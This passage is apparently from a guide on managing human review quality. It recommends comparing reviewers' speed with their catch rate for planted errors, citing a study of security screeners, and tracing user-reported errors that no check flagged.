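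Shrinking review times are another warning sign. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer objects before giving up. Reviewers also get faster as they learn the work, so a manager should compare review times with the catch rate for planted errors. If both fall, reviewers are probably being less careful.

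User-reported errors that no check flagged are the clearest sign of gaps in review, since each one got through the whole system. Staff should trace each error to the tier and the checks that let it through, look for similar cases and add it to the stock of planted errors. But the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the error rate, because people report only the errors they notice and mind. For example, a customer who is wrongly refused $80 will probably write to the shop, but one who receives $80 by mistake has little reason to.
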